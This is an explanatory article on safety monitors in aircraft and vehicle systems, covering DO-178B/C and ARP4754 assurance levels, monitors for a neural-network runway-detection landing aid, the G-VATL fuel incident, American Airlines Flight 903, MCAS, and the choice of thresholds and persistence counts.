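# Safety monitors: detecting dangerous failures in hardware, software and machine-learning components

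## What a safety monitor is and what it must have

A safety monitor is a mechanism that checks another function of a machine for failures that could cause a specific dangerous outcome, and triggers a protective response when it detects one. The monitored function does the useful work, such as steering, braking, dosing a drug or controlling a reactor, and the monitor takes no part in that work. In some electronic car throttles, for example, one processor sets the throttle while another independently reads the sensors and checks the result.

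RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), known to engineers as DO-178B, gives a compact definition of a safety monitor. RTCA is an association of American aviation organisations from government and industry. Its guidelines are not law, but a manufacturer can follow them to get a regulator's approval for aircraft software.

DO-178B describes safety monitoring as a way to guard against specific failure conditions by directly watching a function for any failure that could contribute to one. A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft or on people, such as a descent that ends short of the runway. The monitor guards only against conditions that someone has identified in advance, even if the function performs badly in other ways. Under the standard, designers may build the monitor in hardware, software or both.

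RTCA kept the definition in the next edition, DO-178C, which is dated 13 December 2011 and which regulators recognised in 2013. The US Federal Aviation Administration's paragraph-by-paragraph comparison of the two editions, the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), shows that the text on safety monitoring changed only in number, from 2.3.3 to 2.4.3. RTCA also gave the term a separate glossary entry and cut a neighbouring passage on functions split between parallel components, which had used monitoring as an example. Such small changes were typical of the revision, and *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update of its predecessor, not a rewrite.

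### Observe, decide, respond

A monitor repeatedly observes a function, checks whether its behaviour is acceptable, and responds if it is not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists what a monitor may observe: inputs, internal states, outputs and the state of the surroundings. The monitor checks the behaviour against a safety property, a condition that safety analysts worked out beforehand, such as a limit that the output must never cross. The response can be as simple as an alarm that makes other systems ignore the function's output, as Rushby (2011) describes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The system then switches to a fallback, which is a simpler function or a safe state. All of this must happen in time to prevent harm.

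One example is a landing aid that uses a forward-facing camera as an aircraft approaches the runway. A neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer, finds the runway in each image and draws a box round it. Ordinary geometry then converts the box into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which the pilot or autopilot uses to steer. Dario and colleagues' aid works between 3 nautical miles and about 150 metres from the runway, in clear daylight, with a single marked runway fully in view.

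Engineers have built and flown such systems. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes one from the Swiss company Daedalean. According to AVweb (2022), the system found runways in flight tests whether or not they were in its training data. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) discusses a similar system at the strictest assurance level, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic.

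The aid can fail in two main ways. It may give no position because the network found no runway in the image. Or it may give a confident but wrong position because the network drew its box in the wrong place, for example round a taxiway or well to one side of the runway. This second failure can happen even when the image looks perfectly valid. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes such a case, in which the output is a confident number that the system ought to discard.

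### Turning malfunction into loss

A loss of function occurs when the landing aid stops giving a position, and a malfunction occurs when it gives a wrong one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft system safety, counts both as failures, but they are seldom equally serious. Rushby notes that malfunction is often worse. A pilot whose landing aid goes blank can fly by other instruments, or break off the approach and try again, but a pilot who sees a plausible wrong position has no reason to do either.

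A monitor uses this difference by shutting off the aid's output when it detects a wrong position, turning a malfunction into a loss. It does not restore the correct position.

The exchange therefore helps only where the aircraft can tolerate the loss. In clear daylight with a pilot at the controls, it probably can. In fog, a few seconds before touchdown and with nothing else to steer by, having no position might be as deadly as having a wrong one. The same goes for an aircraft's primary flight controls, which nobody can simply switch off in the air. In these cases the designer needs a backup source of position or means of control.

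How much is tolerable? Aviation answers with a scale of severity. The worse the failure condition, the rarer it has to be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Customary limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large cut in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
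| Major | Significant cut in safety margins or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight cut in safety margins or rise in workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, averaged over the flying hours of every aircraft of the type. The FAA treats them as aids to engineering judgement, and meeting them does not by itself prove that a design complies. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

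Rushby reconstructs where the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour came from. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about 1 in 10⁷ × 100 hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure is still used, although Rushby points out that recent types run to thousands of aircraft and fly much more. Even a fleet of 1,000 on the same schedule, with every condition right at the limit, would have about ten catastrophic events on average.

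The last column of the table gives the software level, or assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and verify a program. The level depends on the worst failure condition the program can contribute to. Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A in DO-178B, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. RTCA warns against reading a level as a failure rate, so meeting level A does not entitle engineers to use 10⁻⁹ for the software in a safety calculation.

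A monitor can save a manufacturer money because DO-178B lets the monitored function drop to the level set by the severity of its loss. If analysts judge a wrong position from the landing aid catastrophic but a missing position only major, adding a monitor allows the aid to drop from level A to level C. If a missing position were merely minor, the aid could drop to level D, which would cut the list of objectives by more than half. The level doesn't change if loss is as severe as malfunction.

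### Level, coverage and independence

RTCA allows the monitored function to drop a level only after the applicant has established the monitor's assurance level, its fault coverage and its independence from the function.

The monitor's software must meet the level required for the most severe failure condition of the function it monitors. In the example, the aid moves down to level C and the monitor has to meet level A. Moving the stricter requirement to the monitor is worthwhile only if the monitor is far simpler than the function. Rushby thinks it can be. A program that only has to recognise a dangerous output may be much shorter than one that has to compute a good one, and a short program is easier to check exhaustively.

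A monitor's fault coverage is the proportion of the faults it is meant to detect that it detects under all necessary conditions. For example, a check that an aircraft's reported position is within 3 nautical miles of the runway will always catch an absurd value, but it will pass a position 50 metres to the left of the true one. That miss lowers the check's coverage only if it was meant to catch such errors, so a monitor can have perfect coverage of a poorly chosen list of faults. A check that works 2 miles from the runway but fails at 200 metres, where the aircraft has least room to recover, has inadequate coverage.

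Independence means that whatever makes the function dangerous does not also disable the monitor or its protective response. If the landing aid and its monitor share a power supply, a voltage drop that corrupts the position may also stop the monitor. If they share a camera, a smear on the lens can corrupt the input to both. Either fault would be a common cause, meaning a single fault that defeats both the function and its monitor. Detecting the error is also useless if the same fault has disabled the switch that should cut off the aid.

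Independence also matters for the rule about single failures. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent of each other. If a common cause can make both the aid and its monitor fail, the two failures count as one, and if the outcome is catastrophic, the design is unacceptable however unlikely the failure is. In practice, separating the two depends largely on where engineers place the monitor and what it shares with the function.

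### Missed detections and false alarms

Every monitor can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a dangerous failure that the monitor does not report. A false alarm is a response by the monitor when the function is working acceptably.

A missed detection lets the original danger through, while a false alarm triggers the fallback and takes away a function that was working. RTCA's DO-178B makes this second point about dissimilar software, where two or more separately written programs do the same job and a comparator checks that they agree. The comparator makes losing the function more likely, both when it detects real errors and when it trips on brief disagreements that exceed its threshold. If losing the landing aid is a major failure condition, genuine breakdowns and false alarms together have to stay near one in 100,000 flight hours.

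It is hard to catch a learned component's errors without also rejecting its correct answers, as an experiment by Dario and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to find runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. By their strict standard, which counted a box as an error if it overlapped the true runway too loosely, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. They then put three monitors in series around it. The monitors stopped roughly half of the wrong answers, catching errors on 9.7% of the images and missing them on 10.5%. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the images.

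Those figures are less encouraging than "half" suggests, because the monitors rejected about two in five answers. About 18% of the remaining answers were still wrong, compared with 20% with no monitor. Rejecting the same share at random would have left 20% wrong. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate a method, and a landing involves many images, so rejecting one image need not mean losing position. But they too judged the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

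### When nobody wrote down the correct output

Engineers verify conventional software against written requirements, and a monitor can be designed from the same requirements. If a requirement fixes the control-surface angle for each stick position and airspeed, a monitor can recompute the angle and compare it with the software's output. The landing aid's network has no such document, because its input is an image and nobody wrote down the correct box for every image a camera might take. Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the team used a network because hand-written rules for picking out features in an image proved too brittle outside controlled settings. Engineers turn to learning because they cannot write the full specification, so the monitor often has no rule to apply either.

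Dario and colleagues point out that a rule about the values of individual neurons would mean nothing in terms of the aircraft's safety. The network's own confidence score is also a poor guide, since networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. A designer can still compare the aid's position with other evidence, such as satellite navigation, or look for statistical signs that an image lies outside the range in which the network does well, but neither method establishes the right answer. This weakens fault coverage more than any other attribute in DO-178B, because engineers can measure on test images how often the monitor catches a wrong box but cannot list beforehand the faults that might produce one.

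## Choosing the failure conditions and the property to monitor

Engineers start designing a monitor by listing the failure conditions, which here are the ways a wrong position could hurt people. They can't list every fault that could cause a wrong position, but this list is far shorter. They then separate losses from malfunctions and set aside any malfunction whose effects the rest of the design already contains. For each remaining malfunction, they write the safety property that the monitor will check.

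### From failure conditions to a property

In aviation, the list of failure conditions comes from a functional hazard assessment, in which analysts work out what would happen if each function failed. Under FAA guidance, they assess the functions of the whole aircraft, each system and individual pieces of equipment.

Software is awkward to analyse this way because a program doesn't crack or wear out, and Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, note that analysts have little guidance on how it can fail. They describe one remedy, a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which supplies guidewords such as omission, commission, early, late and value. The analyst applies each word to each output of the software. For the landing aid, the exercise might go like this:

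| Guideword | What the aid does | Kind of failure | Does the rest of the design contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Gives no position | Loss | Yes, in clear daylight: the pilot sees the blank and breaks off or uses other instruments |
| Commission | Gives a position with no runway in view | Malfunction | No |
| Early | Gives a position before the aircraft is within working range | Malfunction | Yes, if a separate distance reading switches the aid on |
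| Late | Gives a position worked out from an old image | Malfunction | Yes, if each position carries a time and the display rejects old ones |
| Value | Gives a wrong position, for example from a box round a taxiway | Malfunction | No |

The fourth column reduces the number of failures the monitor has to check for. For example, at 60 metres per second, a position that is one second old is 60 metres out, which is dangerous near the ground, but a time stamp deals with this, so the monitor doesn't have to check for it. Each extra check can cause false alarms and, as Fenn and colleagues warn, makes the monitor more complicated and so harder to verify.

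A "yes" entry needs evidence, especially when it relies on the pilot. For example, if an analyst expects the pilot to notice a slow drift to one side, someone should test that assumption about human attention.

Commission and value failures remain. In both, the aid shows a wrong position with confidence, so one property can cover them. A usable property specifies a quantity, a limit on it and the conditions under which the limit applies, all of which are missing from "the aid must be accurate".

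Fenn and colleagues suspect that learned components will need further guidewords, but leave that to future work. They note that a network may perform well over most of its operating conditions and badly in a small part of them, a difficulty that the usual five guidewords obscure. The monitor may then have to reject the network's output throughout that part. A simple check that the output lies within a plausible range would not do this.

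### Why the component's requirements are the wrong source

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, argue that the property to monitor should come from the system's safety case rather than the component's own specification. A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that the whole system is safe enough to use.

Part of their reasoning is that a monitor built from the component's requirements would rarely detect a problem, because developers test critical flight software so heavily against those requirements that it usually meets them. Failures tend to come from faults in the requirements themselves. Rushby, drawing on incident reports and anecdotal evidence from the industry, attributes essentially all flight-software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors. A monitor that checks a bad requirement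 will pass software that meets it, even though the software's behavior is wrong.

Some dangers also arise only at the level of the whole system, which can become unsafe even when every program in it meets its specification. Software requirements mostly describe tasks, such as how to pump fuel from one tank to another. A safety case is about conditions that must stay true, such as every engine having a supply of fuel and the aircraft staying in balance. A monitor can check such a condition independently of how the pumping software works, so it is less likely to repeat that software's mistakes.

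Such a monitor guards against a flaw in the safety case's argument that the function keeps to the property. Littlewood and Rushby accept that if the argument is sound, the monitor will never have a violation to report.

### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

Littlewood and Rushby's main example is an Airbus A340-600, registration G-VATL, which ran short of fuel in two of its tanks on 8 February 2005 while carrying plenty in the others. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes the incident in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007).

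The Virgin Atlantic flight left Hong Kong for London at 16:21 UTC on 7 February with 293 passengers and 18 crew. Each of the A340's four engines draws fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two identical fuel computers keep those tanks topped up from the centre tank, the outer wing tanks and a tank in the tail. Each computer calculates a score for its own health, and only the one with the better score is in command.

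At 19:34 the computer in command lost the outputs that controlled the pumps and valves, as well as the data links that carried its warnings to the cockpit. The other computer should have taken over, but it probably had an even lower health score because of earlier faults, so the faulty one stayed in command. The AAIB never found the root cause, and both computers later passed their bench tests.

From then on each engine had only the fuel in its own tank. The crew looked at the fuel display six times during the flight, never for longer than about 12 seconds, and noticed nothing wrong. At 03:28 the tank for engine 1 reached zero, and the engine ran down about 40 seconds later. The pilots suspected a leak. Twelve minutes after that, engine 4 began to lose power. The captain immediately opened the cross-feed valves, which let engines draw on each other's tanks, and engine 4 recovered. Littlewood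 and Rushby write that both engines flamed out, but the flight recorder shows engine 4 picking up within seconds. The aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel. It diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines at 04:10.

As a backup, separate units called fuel data concentrators could send their own low-fuel signal when an inner tank fell to somewhere between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate tank 1 was emptying, it reached that level 20 to 25 minutes before it ran dry. But the flight warning computer ignored the concentrators unless both fuel computers had failed. The second fuel computer was still sending data, so the warning computer treated it as working and discarded the low-fuel signal.

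The AAIB does not explain why Airbus designed the logic this way. Littlewood and Rushby guess that Airbus wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data than a concentrator and can judge the fuel level better. If so, the attempt to avoid false alarms made the backup depend on whether the computers it was backing up were working. The AAIB recommended that the concentrators' signal should always trigger the warning. It also asked European and American regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large aircraft. European rules already required one on small aeroplanes and helicopters.

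Littlewood and Rushby would have changed the property too. Fuel in the wrong place is an earlier symptom of a failed fuel system than a low level in an engine's tank. A property about fuel distribution might require that no engine's tank fall below its normal band while the tank that should be refilling it still holds fuel. According to the AAIB's timeline, G-VATL violated that condition at 19:41, when tank 1 dropped below 17,200 kg with 5,312 kg still in the centre tank. That was 7 hours and 47 minutes before tank 1 ran dry, whereas the main low-fuel warning, set at 1,000 kg, was not due until 02:58, half an hour before the tank ran dry.

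However, the official report shows that the A340 already had a check of that kind. The fuel computers had rules for detecting failed transfers and should have warned the crew at 19:41, 21:14, 01:28 and 02:28. None of those warnings reached the cockpit, because they had to travel over the data links that had failed. Airbus had chosen the right property to monitor but had put the check inside the function it was meant to watch. To help the crew of G-VATL, a distribution check would have needed its own route to the warning system, and ideally its own fuel sensors.

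A distribution check may also raise false alarms more often than Littlewood and Rushby expected. The A340 moves fuel between tanks to adjust its centre of gravity, and the AAIB notes that some tanks on large aircraft may empty and refill several times on a long flight. The normal distribution of fuel therefore changes from hour to hour, and someone has to specify it for every phase of flight. Still, a false alarm would only send the pilots to a troubleshooting procedure, which is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of seven hours' notice.

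False alarms can do much more harm than that. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a monitor for faults in one of the aircraft's data buses, the shared links between its electronic systems. The monitor tested whether the data on the bus was physically plausible, and its designers had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor classified the bus as faulty and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the displays.

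That monitor met its specification, but the property it checked was a poor sign of the event that mattered, so making the monitor more reliable would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" for how well a property indicates such an event, and they stress that it varies with the situation. Roll rate may be a fair guide to a broken bus in ordinary flight, but it is a bad one in a stall, when the pilots most need their instruments. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the data available, and suggest that the designers should have looked at a more fault-tolerant bus instead.

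### Assigning the assurance levels

Once analysts have graded the failure conditions by severity, they can use DO-178B to assign assurance levels. The monitor takes the level required for the function's most severe failure condition, and the monitored function may drop to the level required for loss of that function.

The rules for dividing levels between parts of a system come from ARP4754, a recommended practice for aircraft development published by the engineering society SAE. According to Fenn and colleagues, the first edition, from 1996, listed a function paired with a monitor among its standard architectures. They say that under the 2010 edition, ARP4754A, a simple monitor is typically assigned level A and the complex function it monitors level C, assuming the aircraft can do without the function for a while.

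Where it can't, ARP4754A lets the designer pair a level A function with an independent level C backup. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels when the main function is a learned component, with the network at level C and a conventional backup at level A. The simple version of that design relies on the main function to detect its own failure and hand over to the backup. They consider this harder for a learned component than for ordinary software.

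ARP4754A also requires at least level C for every part that contributes to a catastrophic combination of failures. DO-178B's wording alone would allow level D for a landing aid whose loss was minor, but under the system-level practice it would be level C.

In December 2023, SAE replaced the 2010 edition with ARP4754B. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from a vendor of requirements-management tools, describes the change as mostly structural. The general principles for assigning levels stayed in ARP4754B, while the detailed procedure moved to ARP4761A, a companion document on safety assessment. ARP4761A has an appendix on assigning levels, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. An applicant who wants to justify a level A monitor with a level C function now has to work from both documents.

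Carmakers do something similar under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run in the opposite order, from D, the strictest, down to A, with ordinary quality management (QM) below A. The standard allows decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that can each satisfy it alone. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM.

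A monitor paired with a complex function corresponds to the last of these. The monitor is assigned ASIL D, and the function needs only ordinary quality management for that hazard. This is a bigger drop than ARP4754A allows. But if losing the function is also dangerous, as with brakes, the function must still meet the level for that hazard. Decomposition doesn't relax the targets for random hardware failures, because it deals with design mistakes.

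### When the severity is set too low

All of this depends on the severity analysts assign to each failure condition. If they set it too low, the rules may never require a monitor. That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018.

MCAS was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight, with the flaps up and a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). During development, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. These details come from the final report of the KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigators, as reproduced by AirInsight.

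Boeing's hazard assessment did consider the malfunction that mattered, which was MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not, and rated its effect in the normal flight envelope as major. According to Bellamy (2019), Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with their trim controls and then cut off power to the stabiliser. In the landing aid's table, this malfunction would have a "yes" in the fourth column, because Boeing relied on the pilot to handle it.

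Because of the rating, Boeing did not have to do two kinds of analysis that are required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts and work out what each failure would do, and in fault tree analysis, they start from the bad outcome and work back to its causes. Either analysis should have led Boeing's engineers quickly to the angle-of-attack sensor. The ban on single failures did not apply either, because it covers only catastrophic conditions.

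So MCAS went into service relying on one angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The 737 MAX had a second sensor and a cockpit alert for when the two disagreed. But because of a software bug, the alert worked only on aircraft with a separate optional feature, which Lion Air had not bought, as the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019) explains. Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, and nothing compared the sensors in order to stop MCAS.

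Such a comparison is about as simple as a monitor gets. It would have shut MCAS off when the readings disagreed, turning a malfunction into a loss of function. Boeing added MCAS for a reason, so the loss would have needed its own assessment, but it is hard to see how the loss could have been worse than repeated nose-down commands based on a false reading.

The major rating was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and MCAS kept activating. The KNKT, as quoted by AirlineRatings, concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and did not fit a rating of major. Under a 2020 act of Congress, the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots need to respond to them.

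MCAS shows a limit of Littlewood and Rushby's advice to take the property from the safety case. The property is only as good as the hazard analysis behind it, and the analysis for MCAS considered the right malfunction but underrated it.

### The requirement for the landing aid

For the landing aid, the failure condition is that the aircraft follows a wrong position and touches down short of the runway or beside it. Given the severities assumed earlier, the monitor has to meet level A and the landing aid has to meet level C.

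A minimum overlap between the network's box and the runway in the image would be a poor property to monitor, because overlap measures the component's own success and tracks the danger badly. When the runway is far away and only a few pixels wide, a small error in the box can mean a large error in position. An overlap check would also miss a mistake in the geometry that converts the box into a position, or a camera knocked out of alignment.

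The position itself is a better thing to limit, and the limit has to tighten as the aircraft descends. An error of 50 metres to one side is harmless at 3 nautical miles. At touchdown it would put the aircraft on the grass beside a runway 45 metres wide. The requirement could read:

> Between 3 nautical miles and 150 metres from the runway, the position the landing aid supplies shall not differ from the aircraft's true position relative to the intended runway by more than the limit set for that distance. If the error exceeds that limit, the monitor shall mark the position invalid and disconnect it from the display and the autopilot, early enough for the pilot to break off the approach safely. The monitor shall do so whatever the aid reports about its own health.

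With the words "intended runway", the condition also covers a taxiway mistaken for the runway and a runway that isn't there. The last sentence is based on the G-VATL incident, in which a computer that still appeared healthy was enough to suppress the backup. The limits and the time allowed depend on how quickly an error can take the aircraft off a safe path.

The requirement also refers to the aircraft's true position, which no instrument on board can measure exactly. The monitor will have to use a substitute, such as a satellite navigation fix, and the designer has to check that the substitute remains valid in a gusty crosswind or a late turn onto the approach. On Flight 903, the roll-rate limit did not remain valid in a stall.

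## Designing the checks, thresholds and timing

The landing aid is required to supply a position within a set distance of the true one. To enforce this, the designer must choose a check that can detect a position error, the threshold at which the check trips, and how long the error must last before the monitor acts. Every kind of check misses some faults, so designers usually combine several.

### Range and rate limits

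The simplest check rejects any value outside fixed limits, such as a position 20 nautical miles from the runway when the aid works only within 3. It needs no second sensor, and it catches broken wires and failed converters, which often push a reading to one end of its scale. It can't catch a wrong value inside the limits, and the limits have to be wide enough for anything the machine might really do. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, air data units on the Airbus A330 accepted any angle of attack from −40 to +90 degrees, although the aircraft in that accident was cruising at about 2 degrees.

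A rate check limits how much a value may change from one sample to the next. At 60 metres per second an aircraft covers 1.2 metres in 20 milliseconds, so if the position from the landing aid jumps 50 metres sideways in that time, the jump must be an error. The check misses a slow drift. It also misses a wrong position that stays constant after the jump, unless the monitor keeps comparing it with the last good one.

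A rate limit also depends on an assumption about how fast the machine can move. That assumption proved wrong on American Airlines Flight 903, an A300 whose displays went blank during a series of stalls.

### Flight 903

The aircraft was descending towards Miami with 165 people aboard. According to NTSB Reports (1997), an online archive of records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it levelled off at 16,000 feet and lost speed. The first officer began a right turn into a holding pattern, and the bank kept increasing even though the autopilot was applying opposite aileron. When the bank passed 50 degrees, the stall warning went off and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then pitched, yawed and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew recovered at about 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously hurt. The Aviation Safety Network adds that the forces on the tail fin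 exceeded its design limit and apparently reached its ultimate limit.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why the pilots lost their displays during the upset. The computers that drew the airspeed, altitude and attitude on the screens, called symbol generators, also checked how fast quantities such as roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed were changing. If one changed faster than its threshold, the symbol generator reset itself and spent several seconds testing whether the data was reliable. Flight recorder data confirms that the aircraft actually exceeded the roll threshold of 40 degrees per second. The captain estimated that the screens showed only a white diagonal slash for 2 to 3 seconds, which left the crew with the standby instruments.

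Littlewood and Rushby describe the check as a monitor on a data bus, but the NTSB, citing Airbus, places both the check and the reset in the symbol generators. Duplicate displays didn't help, because a real roll trips the same limit in every symbol generator. Comparing separate roll sensors might have worked better, since a faulty sensor disagrees with the others and a real roll shows up on all of them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest checksums on the data, or a more sophisticated diagnosis that combines the available sensors.

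Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first report of such a reset during an upset. The NTSB asked for software that would not reset the displays in an upset. In 2002 the FAA proposed that operators of the A300-600 and A310 replace certain symbol generators with improved ones. Avionews' *FAA AD on Airbus Model A300 B4-600, B4-600R, and F4-600R* records the rule that followed.

Equipment may also fail to meet its own specified limits. Learmount, in FlightGlobal, describes an icing incident in which both pilots' attitude displays went blank during violent rolling, well before the aircraft reached the roll and pitch rates the displays were supposed to tolerate. The standard production test did not reach those rates. Engineers need to test both a check and the equipment it protects below and above the threshold.

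### Comparison with other evidence

A monitor can compare two or more channels that measure or compute the same thing. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, a computer can use the median, so a single wild value has no effect. The comparison misses any fault that affects the channels alike, and two channels with the same error can outvote a correct one. According to the ATSB, during a test flight of the Airbus A340 in December 1991, two angle-of-attack sensors on the right side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left.

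Even healthy channels differ slightly, so the threshold has to allow for that. If two channels sample 20 milliseconds apart while the aircraft rolls at 40 degrees per second, their roll angles will differ by 0.8 degrees even though both are working correctly.

If there is no second sensor, or all the sensors could fail together, the monitor can calculate the expected value from other measurements. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. For example, in steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of climb. An aircraft in level cruise with its nose 2 degrees up therefore has an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, so a sensor reading of 50 degrees must be wrong.

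A check based on a physical model can fail where the model is inaccurate. Wind-tunnel and flight-test data supported Airbus's A300 simulator up to an angle of attack of 9 degrees, but NTSB Reports shows that the simulator and Flight 903 began to diverge at 7 degrees. Given the recorded control movements, the simulator promptly rolled back to level, but the real aircraft did not. A monitor built on that model could have rejected correct data when it was most needed.

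For the landing aid, a monitor could predict each position from the aircraft's speed and heading. If it starts each prediction from the aid's last position estimate, a slow drift will corrupt the prediction too. To detect such drift, the monitor needs an independent reference, such as satellite navigation.

### Timing, sequence and checksums

Data can also be correct but late, repeated or out of order. The landing aid's time stamp shows when a position is old, and a counter that goes up by one with each message shows when a message is missing or repeated. A program can also record that it completed its steps in the right order and on time. Watchdog circuits apply the same idea in hardware, using a separate timer to reset a stalled processor.

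The camera has to add the time stamp when it takes the picture, because if the display adds it on arrival, a frozen image will look new every time. None of these checks detects a wrong position that arrives on schedule.

A checksum detects corruption in transit. The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The weakest version is a parity bit, which is set so that the total number of ones is always odd or always even, as agreed in advance. It detects corruption only if an odd number of bits flip. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in 4 billion cases of random corruption.

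The program that produces a value calculates an end-to-end checksum, and the program that finally uses the value checks it, so the checksum covers every buffer, cable and computer between them. It should also cover the label that identifies the value. The checksum can't detect a mistake made before the sender calculates it. If the network draws its box round a taxiway, the resulting position can arrive intact and on time, and only a comparison with other evidence, or perhaps a statistical detector for unusual images, might catch the error.

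### Thresholds and persistence

Suppose the landing aid's monitor compares the aid's sideways position with an independent one 50 times a second. Noise makes the two positions differ even when both sources are working. Assume the noise has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and that the designer sets the threshold at four standard deviations, or 20 metres.

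The chance that a Gaussian value lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. At 180,000 samples an hour, that gives about 11 false exceedances an hour. An approach from 3 nautical miles at 60 metres per second takes about 90 seconds, so a monitor that acted on every exceedance would raise a false alarm on roughly one approach in four.

The designer can require three exceedances in a row before the monitor acts. If the samples are independent, the chance of three is the cube of the chance of one, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the rate drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour. Waiting for two more samples delays the monitor's response by 40 milliseconds. To get the same rate from single samples, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 7.3 standard deviations, or 37 metres, and the monitor would miss much larger errors.

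The extra delay stays at 40 milliseconds only for errors well above the threshold. If a fault shifts the difference by exactly 20 metres, noise leaves about half the samples below the threshold, and each of those resets the count. The monitor then needs 14 samples on average, or 280 milliseconds, to get three in a row above the threshold. A fault that comes and goes quickly may never produce three in a row.

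Noise also limits how small an error the monitor can catch reliably. For nearly every sample to exceed the threshold, the error has to be about four standard deviations above it, or eight in total, which is 40 metres. But the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway is only 22.5 metres from the centreline, so near the runway the designer would need a comparison with a standard deviation below about 2.8 metres.

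Cubing the probability is valid only if the noise is independent from sample to sample. But a gust lasts much longer than 20 milliseconds, and errors in satellite navigation can drift over minutes, so one exceedance makes another more likely. The table shows how the three-in-a-row rule performs when each sample's noise carries over a fixed fraction of the previous sample's, with fresh noise making up the rest.

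| Correlation between neighbouring samples | False alarms per hour of operation | Approaches per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 900 million |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | About 13,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | About 45 |

Single exceedances still average about 11 an hour in every row, but with correlated noise they come in clusters. Even a correlation of 0.5 is too high for the landing aid. With one approach per two-hour flight, it would cause about one false alarm every 25,000 flight hours, while the limit for a major failure condition is around one every 100,000 flight hours.

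Spacing the samples out helps, but it takes time. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, samples must be 22 apart, or 440 milliseconds, before their correlation falls below 0.1, so collecting three nearly independent samples would take almost 0.9 seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure how long disturbances last in recorded flights before they choose a persistence count. Large errors may also be more common in the recordings than a Gaussian curve predicts, which would raise the false-alarm rate further.

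### The time budget

A monitor that detects every fault is still useless if it acts too late. Its time budget has to satisfy:

> time for the error to reach the threshold + time to confirm it + time to respond + time to reach a safe state < time from fault to harm

Carmakers call the right-hand side the fault-tolerant time interval. For a car or a mobile robot, much of the left-hand side turns into stopping distance.

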